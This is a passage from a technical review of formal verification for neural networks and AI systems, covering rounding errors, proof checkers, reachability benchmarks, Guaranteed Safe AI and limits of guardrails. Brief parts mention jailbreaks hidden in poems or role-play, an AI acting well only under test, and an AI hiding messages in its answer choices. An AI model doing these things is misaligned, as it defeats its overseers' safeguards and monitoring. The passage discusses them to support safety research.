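One solution is to replace floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every quantity as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Addition is then exact unless a total becomes too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result, and the remaining rounding errors have known limits. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this as a possible route to sound verification of deployed networks. But developers have to convert the network without losing accuracy, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different verification methods from those in Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

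Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps floating point and bounds its effect. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the top label's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. Without rounding, the label is safe from every change of size up to ε if

lead > L × ε.

Murray adds a term E, the most by which rounding could reduce the lead at any input in that range:

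lead > L × ε + E.

With a lead of 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the first test passes because 0.8 is more than 0.6. If E is 0.3, the second test fails.

An earlier certifier of this kind had a formal proof, but the proof assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates, even though the certifier overestimates how sensitive a network is and this margin might have covered rounding errors. In ordinarily trained single-precision networks, the false certificates were only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. For changes of the usual sizes, Murray's search refuted certificates for test images only in networks whose weights had been deliberately altered. Rounding may therefore seldom matter in practice, but the earlier certifier could not detect when it did.

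The table gives the share of test inputs that each method certified for six single-precision networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and replaced some worst-case estimates with measurements:

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
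| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the images have large total brightness values compared with the change being certified, which makes the possible rounding error large compared with the lead. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and lost little more than one percentage point.

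Checking an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies nothing at half precision, which keeps even fewer digits, and it excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. It also assumes standard rounding. TensorFlow, a widely used program for running networks, breaks this assumption by replacing the very smallest numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software. Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

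### Checking the solver's work

For the crosswind car, the unverified tools are much larger. Daggitt and colleagues report that Vehicle contains about 64,000 lines of code just to connect specifications with training programs and solvers. Theorem provers accept its results without proof. If a bug made Marabou accept a network that violates ψ, the prover would not detect it, because the generated Rocq file does not expose the network's weights. The system theorem would still hold for every controller that satisfies ψ, but it would not apply to the trained network.

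Verifying a mature solver directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because such solvers are complex programs that run on several platforms. Instead, the solver can write a proof each time it runs, and a much simpler program can check it. These proofs are usually trees of case splits, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers that show how to combine the known constraints into a contradiction.

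For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the proof has four branches. In each, the checker supposes that y is greater than 2.5 and combines the limits on the inputs:

| h1 | h2 | Limits and multipliers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| on | off | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |
| off | on | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y = x1 − x2 ≤ 2 |
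| off | off | none | y = 0 |

Every branch contradicts y > 2.5. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the four branches cover all the cases. The solver might search for hours to find suitable splits and multipliers, but nobody has to trust that search, because the check fails if a bug produces wrong multipliers.

The checker's arithmetic also matters. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that Marabou writes proofs of this kind, but its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers. A separate checker, written in Imandra's language, uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct, but is slower. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions so that users don't have to trust the solver. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* saves effort by writing a proof only after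 ordinary verification of its reduced network succeeds.

The fastest tools do not yet fully use these methods. In the 2025 comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, α,β-CROWN did not produce proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) represents networks and checks certificates in Lean, but describes its reimplementation of α,β-CROWN's full optimisation as ongoing work.

If a proof has been checked, users don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the checker, the translation of the property, and the program that reads the network file. The proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors on the device.

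General-purpose proof checkers also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The Lean developers released a fix one hour after receiving a bug report, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a very short false proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

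Independent checkers reduce this risk. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several kernels by different developers, including two written in Rust and one in Lean itself. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each kernel that checks it.

### A wrong scale between two correct proofs

The proofs for the crosswind car assume that the software converts a reading x to (x + 4)/8. A programmer who notices that the road runs from −3 to 3 might write (x + 3)/6 instead. Both formulas give 0.5 at the middle of the road, but at every other position the network would receive the value that the first formula gives for a reading 4/3 as large.

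Now let the wind shift by 0.99 in alternating directions, which is within the permitted limit. The sensor is perfect, and the network always gives the ideal command for the readings it receives:

| Step | Wind shift | Position with correct scale | Position with wrong scale | Reading the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 2 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −1.65 | −2.20 |
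| 3 | +0.99 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 3.23 |
| 4 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −3.15 | |

The car is off the road at step 4. Every reading the network used was within 3.25 and every command satisfied ψ, so Marabou's result is correct. The system proof is also correct, but it applies to software that uses the other formula.

A direct test of the interface would find this mistake at once, because the network should receive 0.875 when the car is 3 units from the middle, and the wrong formula gives 1. A range check on the readings would not have found it. A test drive in light wind might not either, because after a single wind shift of 0.1 the car keeps swinging from side to side by less than 0.1 units.

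Vehicle ensures that both proofs use the same conversion, but the car's software must still match it. The format in which a property is written can also cause misunderstandings. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's original property language had no well-defined syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

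Mismatches of this kind also occur in products. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes one in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. Versions of the code for different processors handled byte order differently, so the messaging system Signal failed to decrypt some data. The mistake was in unverified code around the verified algorithms.

### Conditions that the model leaves out

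A model doesn't have to be accurate to support a safety proof, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. Daggitt and colleagues use a formula for repeated drug doses that overestimates the total concentration, so any upper limit that holds for the overestimate also holds for the true value. But if a model leaves out something harmful that can happen, a proof based on it may not cover the real system.

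In *Case Study* (2019), researchers verified several neural controllers for a small racing car that measures its distance from the walls with a laser scanner, and then tested them on a real car. Shiny surfaces can reflect the laser beam away, which gives a false distance. With all such surfaces covered, the car drove safely in roughly 90 per cent of runs, and faulty scans caused the crashes in the other runs. With the surfaces uncovered, it crashed more often.

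The proofs covered a scanner without these faults, so the crashes do not refute them. When the researchers added similar faults to their simulation, the simulated car also behaved unsafely, which supports their explanation. But they could not train a controller that coped with the faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later learned a model of the scanner's noise from real data, added a network to filter out the worst of it, and verified the car with both the noise model and the filter. The proof then depends on whether the modeled noise resembles the scanner's future noise, which is a statistical question.

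Conventional software shows the same pattern. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes a study of three verified programs that coordinate several computers. Its researchers found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions about the software around the verified parts. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, considered this summary misleading because it omitted that the researchers had spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate) and found none.

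The proofs evidently removed errors from the part of the program they covered, which is usually the hardest part to get right. But users run the whole program, and the proofs gave no protection against failures outside that part, such as those that crash a server.

### Properties that are wrong or missing

A proven property can still leave out something users need. An AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that compressing data with the program and then decompressing the result recovers the original, provided the data fits within the permitted output size (the presentation by Lean gives the full theorem). The theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor, so it doesn't specify how the program must handle damaged or hostile files.

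kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author fuzzed a verified zlib. One bug allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, and no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. In the discussion that bumbledraven started on Hacker News in 2026, a reader objected to the post's title because neither bug was in the proved code. The objection is correct, but the title also reflects how people tend to understand "proved correct".

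A specification can also be plainly wrong. libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. One step of it expands a number y, stored in d bits, to 3,329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder. For d = 4 the divisor is 16, so the program should add 8. The libcrux specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329:

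| y | Correct result | Result from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/16, rounded down to 0 | 1,664/16 = 104 |
| 1 | 3,337/16, rounded down to 208 | 4,993/16, rounded down to 312 |

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported this error. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the library's developers, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The program used the correct formula, so no valid proof could show that it matches this specification, and attempting one would have exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software, the build was set to accept this module's proofs without checking them, although the project's documentation listed the module as verified. Similar settings hid a false lemma, which stated that a function's outputs always fit in one bit, when they range from 0 to 4,095.

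Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a developer of the library, had already replied to the firm's earlier reports. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, argues that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that the bugs found until then were in unverified code. For HACL*, an older library he worked on, the developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, users also found bugs most often in the unverified code. But Bhargavan reports that the developers twice found errors in the specifications.

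Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Bhargavan's reply applies to the nine in unverified code, but not to the other four, which were in specifications and proofs, inside the part described as verified. *Verification Facade*, a second paper by Kobeissi (2026), uses its title to mean real verification that covers less than it appears to.

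In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved. Proving properties of the compiled program, as Claude did for 123 libraries, removes the need to trust the compiler. The proof still depends on the models of the processor and operating system and on the definitions in the theorem. Keles points out that these are much harder for a person to check than a bug report.

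Engineers can therefore test a specification like a program, by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they know. In ML-KEM, expanding 0 must give 0, so testing that one input would have revealed the wrong constant.

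## Guarantees for the whole system

The crosswind car can leave the road even when every proof about its parts is correct, so it seems better to prove something about the complete car. A whole-system guarantee, or end-to-end guarantee, covers the system together with its surroundings, but it has a scope of its own. If x(t) is the state of the system at time t, a typical guarantee has the form

for every starting state x(0) in X0, every behaviour of the surroundings that the model W allows, and every time t up to T, the state x(t) satisfies Φ.

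A reader therefore needs to know the model W, the starting states X0, the time horizon T and the property Φ.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that controls a car's acceleration. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, at about 30 metres per second. The car ahead starts at about 32 metres per second and suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. Several tools proved that the gap stays above this limit for five seconds. The car ahead is still moving at about 23 metres per second then, so the proof doesn't show that both cars can stop safely. It also doesn't cover harder braking or a shorter initial gap.

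### Computing every state the system can reach

The usual automatic method is closed-loop reachability. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in, and extends that set through time. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading, so the computation proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the set X0.
2. Bound the network's commands for all states in the set.
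3. Enclose every state the system can pass through before the next reading, for any command within those bounds.
4. Check that all the enclosed states satisfy Φ.
5. Take the states that are possible at the next reading as the new starting set, and repeat until time T.

The guarantee holds if every check passes. If a check fails, the failure may be at a state that the real system never reaches, so the tool must report "unknown" unless it finds an actual run that violates the property.

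The sets can grow quickly even when the system is stable. Suppose the state is one number x, the next state is x + u, and the network outputs u = −x/2. The true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The interval becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step, so after ten steps it extends to about ±58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

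Splitting the starting set helps, but the number of pieces needed grows with the number of steps. Showing that x is still between −1 and 1 after ten steps takes 58 equal pieces, and showing the same after twenty steps takes 3,326. If a system had four such variables and each needed 58 pieces, the tool would have to follow about 11 million boxes.

A better remedy is to keep the relation between state and command. If a tool can show that u is always within 0.1 of −x/2, the next state is within 0.1 of x/2. The limits on x then shrink from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approach 0.2. The tool could stop after one step here, because the new set lies inside the starting set. All later sets then do too, so the guarantee has no time limit.

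Many systems never produce a set of states that lies inside an earlier one. In the crosswind car, the wind can strengthen by 1 at every step, so after k steps its speed can be anything up to k. Each new set therefore contains states that no earlier set did, even if the tool computes the sets exactly. The proof by induction covers any number of steps because the wind speed cancels out of its formula for the position. Plain intervals also overestimate how far the car can get from the middle. With ideal commands, they allow 5.5 units after two steps, when the true limit is 1.5.

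### What tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which combine continuous and discrete dynamics. Its category for neural controllers complements VNN-COMP, where tools verify networks alone. In 2026, four tools ran on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. The organisers call the competition friendly and don't rank the tools.

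Counting variants separately, the benchmarks contain 23 problems. The tools settled 21 of them, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took on some of these problems:

| Problem | Hidden layers | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 5 × 20 neurons | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steering a simple vehicle to a target | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
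| Holding a quadrotor's altitude | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,466 | Undecided |
| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Avoiding an obstacle, training on sets | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Docking a spacecraft | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

Much of the verification time goes into splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN, divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

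The two obstacle-avoiding controllers have the same design and task. Developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. A change to the component can therefore determine whether a proof about the system is practical.

No tool settled the docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear property, the only one of its kind in the competition. The margin is also very thin. In the worst starting state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a computed set that overstates the speed by 2 per cent already contains a violation. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but CORA's sets grew uncontrollably.

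The other unsettled problem is balancing a pole on a cart, where the network issues 500 commands in ten seconds. CORA proved the property only for a starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of its original volume.

Some verdicts depend on the model's assumptions. Eight of the problems concern a network that advises a pilot to climb or descend, after which the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The tools were applied under two assumptions about the pilot rather than to every sequence of choices. Under the first, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and under the second, the one that brings the aircraft closest to the other aircraft. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft is safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second.

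The tool immrax changes a different part of the model by treating the network as if it responded continuously instead of at intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller that the other three tools had verified misses its target. The network and the physics are the same, so whether the guarantee applies to a real pendulum depends on how often its computer runs the network.

Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, whereas VNN-COMP includes a network with 138 million. Progress is also slow. In 2025, five tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025), and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since. The main improvement in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for one pendulum proof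 from 40 minutes to 14.

### Reachability compared with component-wise proof

A proof about a network, combined with a proof about everything around it, also gives a whole-system guarantee. The two routes have different costs:

| | Closed-loop reachability | Network check plus system proof |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Usually fixed: 10 to 500 commands in most ARCH-COMP problems | Can be unlimited |
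| Automation | A tool computes the sets and checks the property | A solver checks the network, but a person usually finds the contract and writes the system proof |
| Manual effort | Tuning the precision and choosing how to split the starting set | About 1,200 lines of proof for the drug-dosing device |
| Tightness | Uses the actual network, but approximation errors can build up | Can follow the physics exactly, but must allow for every network that meets the contract |
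| After retraining | Repeat the whole computation | Repeat only the network check |

Neither route is always tighter. The crosswind car's system proof fails with a sensor error of 0.5, but reachability might still show that the trained network keeps the car on the road, at least for a limited time. Over a long drive, the inductive system proof has the advantage because it doesn't lose precision as the number of steps grows.

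Reachability is also less automatic than it may appear from the table. The CORA team tuned the tool's settings for each benchmark, and both CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs for the pilot problem. But this work takes far less expertise than devising an induction, and engineers can often attempt it when nobody has found a suitable contract.

### Do only whole-system results matter?

Whole-system results matter because harm is a property of the whole system. A steering network only outputs numbers, but the car it steers can hit someone. A proof about the network is useful only if it makes that less likely.

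Correct components can also fail in combination. Suppose a robot's controller provably gets past any stationary obstacle by moving to one side. Two such robots that meet in a corridor may both move towards the same wall, then both move back, and block each other indefinitely. Neither violates its specification, because the other robot isn't stationary, so checking each controller separately against its specification would not reveal the failure. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026) observes that failures often come from poor coordination and wrong priorities among interacting modules.

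On this view, component results can even do harm, because developers may prove these easier results and present them as evidence of safety. In the benchmarks, a double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" violates its whole-system property, while one labelled "less robust" satisfies its own. This shows that a robust component can be part of a system that violates its specification. It doesn't show that the "less robust" controller is better, because the two properties set different limits.

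The first argument for verifying the neural component alone is that current tools can do this for larger networks. Solvers can check some networks with millions of parameters, while whole-system tools handle about a thousand neurons and a dozen state variables. Requiring whole-system proofs would leave most systems with no proof at all.

Component results are also reusable. A contract for a distance sensor can support arguments about a car, a crane and a drone, whereas a reachability proof for the car does not apply to the crane. Component checks also make faults easier to locate. A failed network check with a counterexample gives engineers a specific input and the wrong output it produces. When a reachability tool returns "unknown", the cause may be the controller, the physics, the property or the tool's own approximation.

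The boundary of the whole system is also not obvious. The pilot-advice problems include two aircraft but assume that the second flies straight. If the second aircraft carries the same advisory system and changes course, the system they describe is only part of the encounter.

A component result and a system proof together give a whole-system guarantee, which settles part of the dispute. The sides still disagree about whether both can be obtained. Defenders of component results assume that someone can write a requirement for each part that is sufficient for safety and that the part can meet. This is true of the crosswind network. For TaxiNet, researchers derived the requirement but could not prove that the camera and network meet it. Defenders of whole-system results assume that someone can model everything relevant to harm and analyse the model. This is possible for a pendulum but not yet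 for a city street.

The sides also have different decisions in mind. Someone deciding whether to put a car on the road needs evidence about the car, which no collection of network proofs can replace. An engineer repairing the car needs to know which part failed. The evidence so far suggests that component results are useful for both purposes, but they support the first decision only when someone has shown what they imply for the whole system.

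### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for whole-system guarantees applies them to very capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of such systems should have to show that they are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
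- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier needs a world model because harm depends on outcomes, and without a model it can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs. The proposal requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and to over-approximate them where feasible. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct with enough computation.

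Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests insufficient for high-risk systems. Testers spent months examining ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

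Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those proofs didn't cover the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

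People and other living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce a harmful virus. Predicting a virus's effects precisely would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The starting data are also missing, since a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and estimates that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

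A reader's comment under Dickson's post objects that the proposals were narrower, and that proving a DNA machine cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no model of the body. This is correct, but such a proof does not cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a longer reply published in early 2025 by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model must be sound, meaning that it covers everything that can happen, but need not be exact. For example, a checker could compare every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because this approach over-approximates what can happen, the checker would also reject some useful gene therapies.

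This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but other parts of the objection remain. The conclusion holds only if the list of surface proteins is complete and there is a proven limit on errors in predicting how each pair interacts. A missing protein would make the model unsound. The check also does not cover other routes to harm, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson mentions.

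Another objection is that guarantees will cover only short periods. The reply is that short periods can be enough if a fallback controller can always take over, as in the Simplex architecture. Another case in the reply is an AI system that hides a message in its answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. If an answer must come with a proof that it is the only acceptable one, the system can choose only whether to give it or decline, and that choice can carry only one bit.

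*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and proposes electricity grids, supply chains and software instead. This narrows the disagreement considerably, but one reader raised a difficulty that remains. The approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and nobody has shown how to over-approximate human psychology soundly. Restricting such a system to answers that a verifier can check avoids the problem, but also excludes much of what people want from the system.

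Runtime monitors are useful even with a perfect proof, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when real data depart from it. A comment under the same reply wrongly claims that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no use for monitors. It also calls useful sound models infeasible.

Later developments support applying the proposal to software. The reply predicted that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, citing a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on a benchmark of mathematical problems. In 2026, Claude proved security properties of 123 existing libraries, which goes far beyond that benchmark. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

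The evidence is much weaker for the physical world. Claude's proofs relied on models of a processor and an operating system, both of which people design and document. Nobody has a comparable description of a city street or a human cell. According to the reply, AI will help write such models and people will check them, but whether this will work remains the main uncertainty. If such models cannot be written, making proofs easier to produce will extend guarantees to more software but not to the outcomes that worry Dickson.

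### What the impossibility proofs exclude

Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern limits that no amount of computing power can remove. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof on 9 June 2026.

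Vassilev considers a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that accepts proofs of statements about them. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement it can never accept a proof of. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt.
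2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many x.
3. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of it for some x. A program could find that proof by trying all prompts and proofs in turn, and then output x.
4. The program needs a fixed amount of code, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
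5. A program far shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement.

A checker that accepts only true statements therefore never accepts such a proof. The argument assumes that the checker is a program and that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev supports the second assumption by arguing that adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. A second version of the argument covers prompts of limited length.

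The article then concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without using any information about that length. No prompt evades a finite rule that blocks everything, or one that accepts only 100 questions that people have reviewed, provided the reviewers made no mistakes. Neither rule would make a good chatbot, so the practical claim also needs the premises that a useful system must accept open-ended language and that filters for such language make errors.

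Good evidence supports that premise. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of text characters, and cites a large competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This evidence alone is enough to make those recommendations sensible.

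Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads each AI-written program before it runs. One rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden operation. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the program for long enough, but no checking method can certify every program that obeys the rule.

One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A method that certified every safe program would settle all such questions, including whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved no program can decide in every case.

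A time limit makes the check possible, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. For some programs, however, no reliable checker is much faster than running them that long. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from deliberately constructed programs, not typical ones.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can both block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends arguments of this kind to AI systems that modify themselves.

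These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular program or a gatekeeper that rejects some safe ones. For example, a gatekeeper could admit only programs that come with a machine-checked proof. It would reject the Goldbach program, but little would be lost. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that the gatekeeper needs a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. Developers can stay within such a set by writing programs with verification in mind.

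### Keeping large models outside the trusted core

Two research agendas from 2026 apply this idea to robots and vehicles that use foundation models. Both start from the premise that nobody can verify the large model itself, and aim to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the model.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable*, which came out of a workshop programme at the AAAI conference, calls end-to-end verification of embodied AI systems computationally intractable. It recommends contracts between perception, reasoning, planning and control, and descriptions of the world in terms that engineers can specify. A requirement such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to prove, and individual pixels have too little meaning to be useful in a specification. A list of objects with their positions and movements offers an intermediate level of detail that testers, verifiers and runtime monitors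 could all use.

In Zheng and colleagues' agenda on cyber-physical systems, the large model has a similar role. It can propose descriptions of a scene, plans and even specifications, but it doesn't control the vehicle directly, and other programs check its proposals wherever someone can state what "correct" means. When the model reports a pedestrian, its contract should require it to supply its uncertainty, the evidence for the report, and the place and time to which the report applies. Developers would update such contracts whenever the model, its training data or its surroundings change.

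The arrangement works best for plans. If a model proposes a route, a small program can check that the route stays clear of every object on the list, however the model found the route. The arrangement works less well for the list itself, because if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the check passes and the car may hit someone. The model is then still effectively part of the trusted core, since the safety argument depends on what it perceived. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description of the scene and that perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. A separate sensor or a measured error rate would have to support the part of the argument that depends on perception.

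So far, there is evidence only for parts of these designs. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* reports no experiments of its own. Researchers have derived contracts and measured error rates for TaxiNet, bounded perception errors over whole runs for small simulated vehicles, and combined proofs with tests for a braking car. None of these systems contains a foundation model. The studies make the approach plausible, but they don't test its central claim that contracts and checks can keep a vehicle safe when it relies on a foundation model for perception.
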